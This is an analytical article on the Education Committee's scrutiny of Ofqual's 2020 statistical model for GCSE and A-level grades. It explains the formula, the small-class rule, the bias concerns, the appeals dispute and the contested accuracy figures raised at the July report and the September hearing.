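# The House of Commons Education Committee's scrutiny of England's 2020 calculated grades

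## How grades were to be set after the 2020 exams were cancelled

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the government closed England's schools to most pupils and cancelled that summer's public exams. The exams regulator, Ofqual, designed a statistical model to produce grades instead. In July the House of Commons Education Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs chaired by Robert Halfon, warned that the system could be unfair to disadvantaged and ethnic-minority pupils. A-level students received their grades on 13 August. The government and Ofqual withdrew those grades within days, after a public outcry. The committee questioned Ofqual's leaders on 2 September.

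Pupils in England take GCSEs at 16 and, if they stay on an academic route, A-levels at 18. GCSE grades run from 9 down to 1 and A-level grades from A* down to E, with U (ungraded) below both. The sixth-form, college or apprenticeship places open to a student depend on their GCSE results. Universities admit students on their A-level results, and most make offers months ahead that hold only if the student reaches stated grades, so a student who falls one grade short can lose a place. About 951,000 students had entered for GCSEs and 275,000 for A-levels in summer 2020, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, an interim report that Ofqual published that August.

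Statistics play a part in grading even in an ordinary year. The exam boards, which set and mark the papers, use earlier results to predict how the national cohort should do in each subject. They start from that prediction when they set grade boundaries, as Ofqual explained in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2025. The prediction roughly determines how many students in the country get each grade, but each student's own grade depends on their exam marks, which were missing in 2020 because the exams had been cancelled.

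### The regulator and the committee

Ofqual is a government department without a minister at its head. A 2009 Act sets its objectives. The most important in 2020 was to secure standards, which means that a given grade should indicate the same level of attainment from one year to the next. Ofqual likens this to keeping a hurdle at the same height, however many people clear it. It must also promote public confidence in qualifications. Its other objectives concern the assessment of younger children, public awareness of qualifications, and value for money. Ofqual concedes that standards and confidence sometimes conflict, when holding the standard leads to results that the public finds unpalatable. It sees its job in those cases as explaining the results.

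Ministers set education policy but do not run Ofqual, which answers directly to Parliament. The Education Committee is therefore an obvious place for Ofqual to account for its work. The committee examines the Department for Education (DfE) and its associated bodies. It can call for witnesses and papers, take evidence in public and publish recommendations. The government replies to these by convention, normally within two months. The committee cannot overturn a policy or order Ofqual to change a formula.

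### From the cancellation to the direction of 31 March

Neither the DfE nor Ofqual had a plan for losing an entire exam season. On 16 March officials gave the Secretary of State for Education, Gavin Williamson, three options: hold the exams on time, delay them to September, or cancel them and award grades from moderated teacher assessment. The officials recommended holding them on time, which Ofqual also preferred. Two days later the government's emergency committee agreed to close schools to most pupils and hold no exams in May or June. *Corporate statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025), a submission to the same inquiry, gives this account.

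On 19 March, the day after the exams were cancelled, the DfE sent Downing Street a paper outlining Ofqual's proposed approach: a grade from teachers for every student, a rank order of students, and a statistical adjustment using students' earlier results and the school's past results in the subject. This outline already contained everything that later became controversial. The Prime Minister approved the approach that night.

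Williamson then had to give Ofqual formal backing. Oldroyd records that its Chief Regulator, Sally Collier, had advised that calculated grades would depart from Ofqual's own rules and conflict with its statutory objectives. Williamson used a direction, a published letter specifying government policy to which Ofqual must have regard. *Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act* (Williamson, 2020), dated 31 March, called for "calculated results" that started from schools' judgements of their students, supplemented by other evidence. Ofqual was to choose the method of calculation, standardise it across schools and ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Appeals were to test whether the process had used the right data and applied it correctly, not whether the teachers had judged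 well. Students who thought their grade too low could sit an exam once schools reopened. Williamson sent a copy of the letter to Halfon.

In his letter, Williamson used the firmer wording "I hereby direct" only for the later exams. On grades, he stated the policy and set out what Ofqual "should" do. He issued the whole letter as a direction, however, and Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it was "fully committed to playing our part".

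Grades were meant to be based on teachers' judgements and to be similar overall to 2019's. The two aims conflicted because teachers' judgements were higher than the 2019 results. Without adjustment, the judgements would have raised the share of A* grades at A-level from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%.

### What schools sent to the exam boards

Ofqual asked each centre (a school, college or other body that enters students for exams) for a centre assessment grade, or CAG, for every student in every subject. This was the grade the student would most likely have achieved had the exams gone ahead. The centre also had to rank the students within each grade from most to least secure. Schools Week's *Coronavirus an explainer on how grades will be awarded this summer* gave the example of a school with 15 pupils on a grade 5 in GCSE maths, which would rank them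 from 1 to 15. Ties were not allowed, which made ranking demanding in a subject where the average centre had about 130 entrants in 2019.

Two members of staff, one of them the head of department, signed off each set of judgements, and the head of the centre declared them correct. Centres were not to tell students or parents what they had submitted.

Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggested that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades. In the studies it relied on, roughly half of teachers' estimates were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. The correlation between estimated and actual grades ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. Most of that research concerned predictions for university applications, which teachers make for a different purpose. A correlation of 0.8 also leaves many students in the wrong order. Ofqual's model nonetheless used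 the order as if it were exact, because Ofqual had committed to leaving every centre's ranking as submitted.

Submissions closed on 12 June, by which time the exam boards held more than five million centre assessment grades (CAGs) and rank positions. Ofqual acknowledged in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 arrangements* (2020) that teachers had had no national training in making these judgements to a common standard. It told heads that almost every centre should expect some adjustment in at least one subject.

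### The standardisation model

Ofqual had consulted on whether to trust the centre assessment grades unless the statistics contradicted them, or to give the statistics more weight. It proposed giving the statistics more weight, and 54% of respondents agreed. After trying several methods on 2019 data, it chose what it called the Direct Centre-level Performance approach. This was a fixed statistical formula, not a machine-learning system, and the exam boards applied it subject by subject.

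The calculation began with the centre's past results in the subject, using three years of results for A-levels and one or two for GCSEs, depending on when the reformed version of the subject had its first exams. Ofqual then adjusted this record for any change in the students' prior attainment, measured by GCSE results for A-level students and by tests at age 11 for GCSE students. To do so, it sorted students nationally into ten bands of prior attainment and worked out how often each band had reached each grade. In the interim report's illustration, 78.6% of students in the top band got an A or better, against 1.1% in the bottom band. Ofqual used these national rates to predict grades for both the centre's past students and its current ones, and adjusted the centre's record by the difference between the two predictions.

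For each grade *k* at each centre *j*, the formula was:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

The terms are these:

- **P** is the share of this year's students at the centre whom the model predicts to get grade *k* or higher.
- **C** is the share of the centre's past students who got grade *k* or higher.
- **q** is the share of this year's students who would get grade *k* or higher if they performed like students nationally with the same prior attainment.
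- **p** is the same prediction for the centre's past students.
- **r** is the proportion of students whose prior attainment the boards could trace, taking whichever is lower of the past and current figures.

The expression simplifies to P = C + r(q − p). If a centre had no traceable records, r was zero and it got its past results again. If it had full records, the whole adjustment was added to those results. Because only the difference between q and p counted, a centre whose students had regularly done better or worse than their prior attainment predicted kept that advantage or disadvantage.

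The formula also made no allowance for a centre's results improving or declining over time. Ofqual considered projecting such trends but decided against it because an earlier analysis of GCSE results had found that only 0.8% of centres had beaten the average national change two years running. That is a fair reason to distrust projections for centres in general, but it meant that the formula did not allow for further improvement at the few centres that really were improving.

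Finally, the exam boards assigned grades to each centre's students in rank order, matching the centre's predicted grade distribution as closely as whole numbers of students allowed. This step did not use the centre assessment grades (CAGs) that teachers had submitted. In Ofqual's example of a centre with 35 entrants, the first three students received an A* and the last received a U.

### A worked example

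Take an invented centre with 50 entrants for an A-level. In the past three years 10% of its students got an A, many more got a B, and nobody got an A*. This year's group has better GCSE results, good enough to predict 5 percentage points more grades at A or above but no additional A*s. The boards can match 80% of students to their records. The predicted share at A or above is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × (10% + 5%) = 14%,

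or 7 students out of 50. The students ranked first to seventh get an A. The eighth gets a B, whatever the CAG. If the teachers had put down twelve As, five students lose a grade, and the model has no means of finding out whether the teachers were right about them.

At A* the sum is zero plus zero, so the top-ranked student cannot get one, however brilliant. A slightly stronger year group would not change this. One student in 50 is 2% of the entry, so the predicted share must reach about 1% to round up to one student. With 80% of records matched, that requires a predicted rise of 1.25 percentage points.

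The real process also made national adjustments, which could change the grades of students near a boundary. The boards gave every student a notional mark by spacing the students in each grade across a 100-mark band in rank order. They then moved the boundaries so that the subject's national results came close to the national prediction. Under Ofqual's formula, the top student in the invented centre would be about 7 marks short of an A* and would get one if the national boundary fell by more than that. An A* was therefore still possible, but it depended on the subject's national results rather than on anything the student had done.

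### Small classes

A centre's record in a subject says little if only a handful of students have ever taken it there. For small entries Ofqual therefore fell back on the CAGs. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total past entry, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers:

- below 5, students received their CAGs;
- from 5 to 15, the boards blended the CAGs with the model, with the model's weight rising steadily;
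- above 15, the model alone set the distribution.

A centre with 6 entrants in 2020 and 18 over the previous three years would have a harmonic mean of 9, which puts 60% of the weight on the CAGs and 40% on the model. Because the harmonic mean can never exceed twice the smaller number, the CAGs carried at least some weight in any class of seven or fewer. A centre new to a subject had no past entry, so its students received their CAGs however many there were. Private candidates, whom the centre had entered but not taught, were left out of the calculation, and the boards put them back into the rank order afterwards.

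The rule is statistically sensible, but it gave an advantage to students in small classes, because CAGs tended to be generous. Ofqual foresaw this and chose to let overall results rise nationally rather than offset the generosity by marking larger centres down. That decision kept the advantage from lowering grades in large classes, but students in those classes still had to compete with students whose grades the model had not set. The effect varied widely by subject. On 2019 figures, about 65% of A-level music students were in entries at or below the threshold of 15, compared with 5.5% in mathematics.

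Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020), first published on 7 July, required the exam boards to use the method, but the annex setting out the standardisation process came only in a later update. On 27 July, Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) pointed schools to a short film and a factsheet about the model, and said Ofqual would publish the precise details on results days.

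## The July 2020 report: warnings of bias and calls to publish the model

The committee began asking about the model before Ofqual had settled on it. On 10 June 2020, two days before centres had to submit their grades and rankings, it questioned two panels of witnesses (Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). The first panel was Zubaida Haque, interim director of the Runnymede Trust, a race-equality think tank; Lee Elliot Major, professor of social mobility at the University of Exeter; and Kevin Courtney, joint general secretary of the National Education Union. The second was Sally Collier, for Ofqual; Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's executive director for strategy, risk and research; and Tom Bewick, who led the Federation of Awarding Bodies.

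On 11 July the committee published its report, *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020). It warned that the system could be unfair to disadvantaged pupils, ethnic-minority pupils, children in care and pupils with special educational needs or disabilities (SEND). The committee was concerned that teachers might underrate pupils from certain groups. It was also concerned that a school's past results might hold down pupils who were doing better than their predecessors, even if every teacher had judged perfectly.

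### Bias in teachers' judgements

Halfon told the witnesses that, according to the government, predicted grades were accurate 39.1% of the time for Black students and 53% for white students. Low accuracy alone does not show that teachers underrate a group, since predictions are more often too high than too low. Haque cited more direct evidence from research by the academics Gill Wyness and Simon Burgess, and said teachers tend to underestimate the results of Black Caribbean boys, Gypsy, Roma and Irish Traveller pupils, and high-attaining working-class pupils.

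Meadows had reviewed the research for Ofqual and called the evidence mixed. A-level predictions for ethnic-minority students tended to be too low for the most able and too high for the less able. The two accounts are closer than they sounded at the hearing, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a group's average while its strongest students still miss their university places.

Haque also argued that Ofqual had to check for bias whatever the research had found so far, because public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. Ofqual's safeguards at this stage were mainly procedural. It required senior staff to sign off the judgements and gave schools guidance on avoiding bias. At the suggestion of the charity Race on the Agenda, it also advised heads to compare their school's past predictions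 with the grades that different groups later achieved.

Ranking students was a more serious problem than grading them. Courtney told the committee that teachers had never ranked students systematically before, and that nobody was moderating the rankings between schools. Jonathan Gullis, a Conservative member and former teacher, said his partner, a head of religious education, had spent seven or eight hours with colleagues ranking pupils, some of whom she had not taught. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) warned in written evidence that rankings were highly uncertain, particularly for students between the very top and the very bottom.

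In *Halfon right*, a commentary on the report, Sherwood, a consultant, and Cuthbert, an emeritus professor, argued that anyone looking for bias should look in the rank order. This follows from the model's use of the ranking instead of the CAGs in larger classes. At the invented centre in the worked example, seven of the 50 students get an A, so a student whom prejudice had moved from sixth place to ninth would get a B. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, because the model compared centres with their own past results and did not compare students within a centre.

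The committee nevertheless put much of its hope in standardisation. Tes' *MPs warn of 2020 GCSE and A-level grading bias* (2020) quotes it as saying that the model would "play a crucial role in ensuring fairness", given the risks of bias, inaccuracy and grade inflation. Dickens's *5 ways MPs believe this year’s grading system can be made fairer* reports that the committee was also "extremely concerned" that the model seemed to have no means of identifying groups that had lost out. The committee wanted Ofqual to look for such groups and raise their grades if it found any.

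Ofqual had already considered and rejected something similar. Lough, in *Covid-19 GCSE grades*, reported that Ofqual's consultation had raised the possibility of adjusting the standard for different groups of students to reproduce their historical results. Ofqual called the assumption behind this "perhaps questionable". Adjusting a whole group's grades upward is difficult because it requires an estimate of how the group would have done in the exams, and it also raises the grades of members whom teachers had ranked fairly. In September Meadows told the committee that Ofqual would have reconsidered if its data had shown bias, but that the data had not. Some members disputed this finding.

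### Outliers and improving schools

Elliot Major saw the use of earlier results as one of the system's strengths, but he worried about outliers, including pupils who leave their work to the last minute, as he had done. He thought boys, poorer pupils and the youngest in the year were more likely to do this.

Sherwood and Cuthbert quote two written submissions that the committee used in its report. A research centre at University College London warned that using historical data could penalise "atypical" students, such as high achievers at schools with poor past results. The Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, criticised Ofqual for leaving schools' trajectories out of the model. It thought the "turnaround" schools that would suffer were likely to serve poorer communities disproportionately. If so, a rule that took no account of pupils' backgrounds could still harm disadvantaged pupils more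 than others.

An analysis by the data firm SchoolDash, published in Schools Week, suggested that more than 5,000 pupils in Year 11, the GCSE year, were at rapidly improving schools and could lose out. It found 15 schools, with 1,600 Year 11 pupils between them, where the Progress 8 score had risen by at least 0.8 of a grade in 2019. (Progress 8 compares pupils' GCSE results with those of pupils who had similar scores at the end of primary school.) Five thousand pupils is about one in 190 of those entered for GCSEs, so the effect on them would not show up in a national average. Because the analysis relied on 2019 results, it could indicate how many schools might improve rapidly in a year, but not which ones would have done so in 2020.

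Meadows told the committee much the same in June. Some schools would have improved and others would have had a bad year, but Ofqual could not reliably tell which. Ofqual was using 2019 data to test whether each candidate model treated types of school evenly, including free schools, which are state schools independent of local authorities and often new. So far, the approaches that worked well on average had also worked well for each type.

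That was a sensible test, but it did not address the Sutton Trust's point. Some free schools are improving and some are getting worse, so a model can be accurate for free schools on average while being wrong about every one that is changing. The committee asked Ofqual to explain how it had been fair to schools without three years of past results and to those with small, variable year groups.

### The dispute over publishing the model

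The committee's most urgent demand was that Ofqual immediately publish the model, with a memorandum on the decisions and assumptions behind it. Ofqual replied that students, parents and teachers needed to understand the calculation and that it would publish full details "in due course". On 15 July it said only that they would come "in the coming weeks". Tes reported in *Release of GCSE grading details may come after results* (2020) that it had asked twice whether this meant before results days, and that Ofqual would not confirm it. Halfon admitted to Tes that the committee could not force publication, but he repeated the demand the next day in *Ofqual must not be afraid of scrutiny* (Halfon, 2020).

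On 21 July Ofqual published an outline of how the boards were producing results, and presented it at an online symposium attended by about 150 people. It expected results to rise by about 2% at A-level and 1% at GCSE, and expected that attainment gaps would generally not widen. It withheld the complete method until A-level results day, 13 August, 33 days after the committee's report. In a letter to Halfon on 6 August, Ofqual (2020) said that publishing the method earlier might disclose results or lead students to believe, wrongly, that they knew theirs.

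Christian Wakeford, another Conservative member, returned to the matter on 2 September and complained that the delay had increased students' anxiety, according to the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said that until centres had submitted their grades, Ofqual could not publish anything that might influence teachers. After that, it could not publish anything that would let people work out their results early. Meadows then said Ofqual had withheld essentially "the algebra and the definition of what would be a small centre" until results day.

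Submissions had closed on 12 June, so only the second constraint still applied when the committee reported. How far that constraint justified the delay depends on what a reader could have done with each missing piece.

Students could not have worked out their grades from the algebra alone. They would also have needed their place in the rank order, which centres were not to reveal, the school's past results and the prior attainment of the whole year group. Teachers had most of this and could have estimated how many students would get each grade, but not with certainty, because the boards still had to adjust the national grade boundaries. Ofqual's other reason, that people would make confident but wrong calculations, is more persuasive here.

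Publishing the definition of a small centre would have revealed more. A teacher whose class fell below the threshold of 5 would have known that the CAGs would stand, and so would have known every student's result. Ofqual's defence is therefore strong on this point. But the definition also determined which students' grades the model would not set, so it was one of the features that most needed outside scrutiny.

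Ofqual could have published the main formula in July without the small-centre thresholds, so that critics could examine how it treated improving schools and outliers. It could also have shown the whole model to more statisticians in confidence. Its external advisory group had ten members, one of whom was associated with the Royal Statistical Society, but Halfon said the society felt it had offered a lot of help and that Ofqual's conditions had made that help impossible to give.

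Late in the September hearing, Taylor said that Ofqual had published details of the algorithm "at the earliest opportunity we could". Halfon interrupted, "You didn't". He said the committee had asked for publication well in advance so that people could scrutinise the model, but Ofqual had published it on results day. Taylor cited the risk of revealing results. He had a case for withholding some details until 13 August, but not all of the algebra.

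### Who could appeal, and on what grounds

Appeals mattered more than usual because Ofqual was relying on them to correct grades that the model got wrong. As Williamson had directed, appeals did not test teachers' judgements. Sherwood and Cuthbert wrote in July that centres could appeal only over wrong data or an administrative error by the exam board. Students who suspected bias or discrimination could complain, but they needed evidence.

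Collier defended the restriction in June. She said "the whole system could have ground to a halt" if students could appeal simply because they disliked a teacher's grade. Bewick compared the arrangement to contesting a parking ticket, where the driver must challenge the procedure rather than the decision. Halfon found it "incomprehensible" that a student from a disadvantaged family should be expected to know whether a grade was biased. He argued that better-off parents would know how to lobby an MP or find a lawyer. Collier did not claim to have "any easy answers" about how a student could prove discrimination.

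In its report the committee called proving bias "an almost impossible threshold" for a pupil without support. It asked Ofqual to publish, before results day, an explanation of what evidence a complaint would require, with case studies. It also wanted pupils with SEND to be able to see the evidence behind their grades. Sherwood and Cuthbert thought these proposals left the grounds for appeal too narrow and wanted appeals against the grade itself. They pointed out that Scotland was allowing schools to submit evidence that a grade was unfair, and that Ireland offered a final review by independent scrutineers.

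Ofqual published a student guide to appeals and complaints on 6 August, a week before the A-level results. The guide gave examples to help students judge whether they might have evidence of bias, and contact details for the Equality Advisory and Support Service. This partly met the committee's request, though examples are less definite than a published threshold. Ofqual's final guidance to exam boards, issued the same day, kept the proposed grounds for appeal and added examples of when they might apply.

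By September Ofqual was describing a broader appeals system than the one MPs had criticised. Taylor said its guidance allowed an appeal on behalf of even a single outlying student whom standardisation had harmed. Halfon objected that appeals had still depended on proof of bias or discrimination. Meadows replied that a centre could present evidence of an unusually strong student that year. Taylor then said that students could act for themselves over bias or discrimination, but only the centre could appeal against the effect of the model.

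Halfon had therefore understated what a centre could do. Even so, an exceptional student at a low-performing school depended on the school to bring the case, and by then might already have lost a university place. (A separate proposal to allow appeals based on mock exams lasted only a few days.)

The restriction became harder to defend after 17 August, when the government and Ofqual replaced the calculated grades with CAGs, except where the calculated grade was higher. A student whose grade the model had lowered could usually expect support from the school, which had submitted the higher grade, but a student unhappy with a CAG was in dispute with the school itself. David Simmonds, a Conservative member, said schools were in effect marking their own homework, and that some were refusing to discuss the evidence with students.

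Taylor answered that without an exam there was no independent piece of work to settle such a dispute. Halfon suggested letting students appeal with their headteacher's approval. Taylor pointed out that a school could already tell the exam board if it accepted that it had made a mistake. Neither arrangement would have helped a student whose headteacher disagreed.

Students could also sit exams in the autumn. A-level exams were to run from 5 to 23 October, with results by Christmas, and GCSE exams from 2 to 23 November, with results by February. The A-level results would come too late for anyone who needed them to start university that autumn. The committee wanted the DfE to set minimum requirements for teaching support, because students with the least help at home were the least likely to have a tutor.

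### The helpline and the data

The committee had more success with its request for a helpline. In June Halfon asked for a freephone number that any parent could ring about appeals, and Collier agreed to consider it. Meadows said Ofqual already ran a public helpline and had taken thousands of calls since exams were cancelled. The August letter confirmed that calls to Ofqual would cost the standard network rate, but the government's Exam Results Helpline would be free and its advisers would receive the same briefing and training as Ofqual's staff.

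Julie Swan, Ofqual's executive director for general qualifications, told the September hearing that Ofqual had run ten phone lines around results day instead of the usual two. Apsana Begum, a Labour member, had heard from constituents that the National Careers Service, which ran the free line, was passing callers to other numbers. Swan had not heard this and promised to follow it up. She added that some students with SEND had complained that their schools had ignored the adjustments they would have had in an exam, such as extra time. Some schools had confirmed this, and the exam boards were considering those cases as appeals.

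The committee also asked Ofqual to compare attainment in 2020 with earlier years for different groups of pupils, and to publish anonymised data on appeals by school type, region, gender, ethnicity, SEND, care status and eligibility for free school meals. Ofqual later published *Student level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, which covers the calculated grades, the CAGs and the final grades. In 2021, after another appearance before the committee, Ofqual wrote that it had worked with the DfE, the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the university admissions service UCAS to make available all the data used in the model.

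Its commitment on appeals was weaker. When Begum asked Ofqual to confirm that the breakdown would appear, Swan said that it would publish data but could not say when or in how much detail. The formal response to *Getting the grades they've earned* followed on 24 September, more than five weeks after the calculated grades were withdrawn. The breakdown mattered because it could test Halfon's charge that the system favoured "the well-heeled and sharp-elbowed". A count of appeals alone would not be enough, since Begum said that some pupils in her constituency had decided not to appeal because they did not think it was worth it.

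## The September 2020 session: was the algorithm fair and accurate?

On 13 August 2020, A-level students in England received their calculated grades. Roberts and Danechi (2021) report in *Coronavirus*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the standardisation model had lowered 39.1% of the grades submitted by centres (CAGs), or about 280,800 of 718,276, raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but 3.3% of all entries fell by two and 0.2% by three or more. The switch to CAGs came four days later.

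The calculated grades had disappointed students even though the national share of entries at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019. When the committee questioned Ofqual's Roger Taylor and Michelle Meadows on 2 September, the MPs and witnesses often disagreed because the MPs were comparing the calculated grades with teachers' judgements, while Ofqual was comparing them with earlier exam results.

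### Richer and poorer students

Halfon said that standardisation had cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.42 percentage points for students from lower socioeconomic groups, compared with 8.34 for those from higher ones. Meadows replied that students' final grades were what mattered, and that by this measure the groups' results had shifted no more than in previous years.

The rates in Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), a supplement to its interim report, show that both were right. Ofqual used an index of child poverty in students' home areas to divide them into three groups of roughly equal size. These are the A-level results at C or above for the poorest and the best-off groups:

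| | Poorest third | Best-off third | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 exams | 74.03% | 81.12% | 7.09 |
| 2019 exams | 72.64% | 80.29% | 7.65 |
| 2020 CAGs | 85.02% | 89.30% | 4.28 |
| 2020 calculated grades | 74.60% | 80.96% | 6.36 |

Teachers had put the poorest group 12.4 points above its 2019 results and the best-off group 9 points above. Bringing both groups back towards 2019 therefore lowered the poorest group's results more. The gap between the groups was wider under the model than under the CAGs, but still narrower than in either exam year. At every other grade boundary, the gap in calculated grades was also narrower than in either exam year.

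Part of Ofqual's explanation was that better-off students had less room to rise, since four-fifths of their grades were already at C or above. The results at A or above, where both groups had room to rise, fit this explanation. The model lowered the share of grades at that level by 10.39 percentage points for the poorest group and 11.44 for the best-off.

Taylor told the committee that standardised results were better for students from lower socioeconomic groups than unstandardised ones, which is more than these figures support. If "better" means a smaller gap, that was true at A* and at A or above, but the gap was smaller under the CAGs at B or above and at every lower threshold. Halfon's comparison was the relevant one for a poorer student who needed Cs.

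Ian Mearns, a Labour member, objected that a model that reproduced earlier gaps could still be unfair, because the earlier results were biased. He chaired the governors of a school where many pupils arrived late in their primary years, still learning English, and then flourished at secondary school. Their test results at 11 would understate what they could do. Meadows said Ofqual had looked specifically at students with English as an additional language and found no bias. The formula partly supports her answer, because if a school regularly taught such pupils, its past GCSE results would already reflect their later progress. The formula could still have been inaccurate if the number of these pupils had changed sharply.

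Taylor accepted that Ofqual had reproduced the effects of unequal educational opportunity. He said that its task was to estimate the results students would most likely have achieved, and that correcting for inequality would not have been appropriate.

### Small classes and private schools

Tom Hunt, a Conservative member, asked how anyone could have expected the public to support a rule that gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. He said it had produced a significant increase in A* and A grades at private schools but not at comprehensives. Taylor agreed that the rule had helped private schools, but said standardisation as a whole had reduced their advantage.

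This time Ofqual compared the calculated grades with the CAGs, while the MP compared them with earlier years. For the top grade, results after the switch to CAGs are consistent with Taylor's claim. Roberts and Danechi show that the share of A* grades at independent schools rose by 11.3 percentage points from 2019, compared with 6.6 across all centres and 4 at further education colleges.

The claim is harder to defend for grades as a whole. The model lowered 33.8% of CAGs at independent schools and 45.6% at further education colleges. Ofqual cautioned that these shares depend on how generously each type of centre had graded as well as on class size, so they do not measure the effect of the small-class rule alone.

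Halfon asked why Ofqual had not sought help if it knew that large colleges would lose out. One remedy would have been to apply the model to more small classes. Ofqual had simulated different class-size thresholds on 2019 data, assuming that teachers would put 30% of students one grade too high. With the thresholds it chose, 5 and 15, the share of A-level grades at A or above exceeded the statistical prediction by 0.89 percentage points. Thresholds of 1 and 10 would have cut the gap to 0.43 points, but would have meant using the model where it was least reliable.

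### What the accuracy figures measured

The accuracy figures quoted at the hearing ranged from under 50% to 98%, largely because they measured different things.

Halfon cited an accuracy figure of 60%, which was roughly how often the model predicted a student's exact grade when Ofqual tested it. Ofqual had used results from earlier years to predict the 2019 grades, then compared the predictions with the grades students actually got. Wakeford pointed out that the figure was below 50% in some subjects.

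These figures assumed a perfect rank order, because Ofqual's tests of the algorithm ranked students by their actual 2019 marks, which no teacher could have known in advance. Meadows accepted that real rankings would contain some error, but said that teachers were "extremely good" at ranking and that nobody could measure the error without a standardised test. Accuracy in 2020 was therefore probably lower than in Ofqual's tests, by an unknown amount.

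Meadows preferred to count predictions that were right to within one grade. These were 98% of predictions at A-level and 96% at GCSE, against a customary benchmark of 90%. According to Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, 51 of 55 individual A-level subjects passed the benchmark once centres with fewer than ten entrants were left out, but only 12 of 22 GCSE subjects did. Ofqual thought the GCSE tests slightly understated the model's accuracy, because they mostly had fewer years of past results to draw on.

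Accuracy to within one grade is also a lenient test. In 2019, 68% of A-level grades were an A, B or C, so a model that gave everybody a B would have been accurate by this measure for 68% of entries. Giving a B to a student who deserved an A would count as accurate, even if the student lost a university place as a result.

Meadows was reassured that the model's rate of exact matches was similar to the chance that a student's grade would stay the same if a senior examiner had marked the work. Mearns had heard that re-marking might raise up to a quarter of grades, and Taylor said that errors went in both directions. Exams are less precise than most people suppose, but comparing the model with ordinary marking makes it look better than it was. The comparison relies on the perfect rankings. A student with a badly marked paper can also ask for it to be reviewed, which was impossible in 2020 because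 there was no paper.

Taylor also said that 98% of the grades awarded were the same as the CAG or within one grade of it. The interim report gives the figure as 96.4%. Both figures measure agreement with teachers and do not show whether the teachers or the model were right.

The smallest figure, 0.2%, was the share of results that Ofqual had identified as potentially anomalous, which at A-level would be about 1,400 results. It was not an estimate of how many grades were wrong. Taylor thought that roughly a third of students had probably received a grade one higher or lower than they would have got in the exam. One warning sign of an anomaly was a school whose CAGs were not inflated overall but included one student far above the rest. This test would have missed an exceptional student at a school that had inflated everyone's CAGs.

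Wakeford did not accept that the problem was limited to a few anomalies. He knew of one college where the model had marked down more than 70% of students.

### A thousand students with an 80% chance of an A

Taylor used an example to explain why a method that Ofqual considered fair had seemed so unfair to students. In the example, 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, so each could reasonably think of themselves as an A-grade student. In a normal year, about 200 of them would have a bad day in the exam and get a B. To keep national results steady, the model also had to give about 200 of them a B, and it used the statistics and the teachers' rankings to choose them.

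The example also shows how CAGs could be too high even if every teacher was honest. An A is the best single guess for each of the 1,000 students, but giving all of them an A produces 200 too many. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would perform on a good day.

Correcting the total number of each grade can make more individual grades wrong. Suppose the ranking doesn't help predict which students would have had a bad day. If all 1,000 students get an A, 800 have the right grade. If 800 get an A and 200 get a B, the expected number of correct grades falls to 680 (640 As and 40 Bs). A more informative ranking would reduce the loss, and a perfect one would make every grade right. Ofqual's testing could not reveal this trade-off, because Ofqual adjusted every model to reproduce the national results before comparing the models' accuracy.

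There was still a good case for standardising, because some centres were much more optimistic than others. Without an adjustment, two equally able students could get different grades because of where they studied. Julie Swan said that after the switch to CAGs, Ofqual had heard from centres that had kept their grades close to past results and feared that students at more generous centres had gained an advantage. Simmonds was receiving far more complaints about the switch than about the original A-level results.

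Swan thought it debatable whether an inflated grade was an advantage, since it might put a student on a course they were not ready for. But an applicant who lost a place to someone with an inflated grade would still have been disadvantaged.

Taylor said that to call the grades fair, even if they were fair across the population, "just fails to recognise what happens to students". Students can affect their own result in an exam, but the 200 students in his example would have lost an A without doing anything.

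### What Ofqual tested

The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, had blamed the results on a "mutant algorithm". When Mearns asked at what point it had mutated, Meadows replied, "I don't believe that the algorithm ever mutated." The formula had worked as Ofqual designed it.

Meadows said Ofqual had tested 11 or 12 models, and the interim report describes 11. Eight used regression, which estimates how students' marks or grades depend on their prior attainment, and three started from each centre's own past results. Ofqual compared the models on four A-levels and four GCSEs. The three based on past results were consistently among the most accurate, and were also easier for four exam boards to apply in the same way to as many as 157 qualifications.

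Ofqual then checked whether the errors of the two leading candidate models were related to the make-up of a centre, including its students' sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs and poverty. Across three A-levels and five GCSEs, it found mostly very small effects. The largest was in GCSE history, where an increase of 10 percentage points in a centre's share of white pupils on free school meals went with a prediction 1.6 points too high at grade 4 or above, which would have favoured the centre. The analysis compared whole centres, so it could not reveal harm to particular students within them.

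Halfon's main complaint was that Ofqual had held the CAGs since 12 June and should have used the two months before results day for a trial on 2020 data. Meadows answered that Ofqual had compared the model's grades with the CAGs and searched for anomalies, which produced the 0.2% figure. Taylor added that Ofqual had considered extra rules to correct the anomalies in advance. Its lawyers had advised that these would involve arbitrary judgements it could not justify, so it relied on appeals. It had also been discussing with the exam boards how to tell affected students on results day that they probably had a strong case for appeal.

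Halfon was therefore wrong if he meant that Ofqual had not looked at the 2020 grades before issuing them. A trial that year could only have shown where the model and the teachers disagreed, not how accurate the model was, because there were no exam results to check it against.

His question about high-achieving students at weaker centres was better founded. Meadows said Ofqual had analysed the effect on them but had not published the work, and she saw no reason to withhold it. Without it, outsiders had no good way to judge whether 0.2% was realistic.

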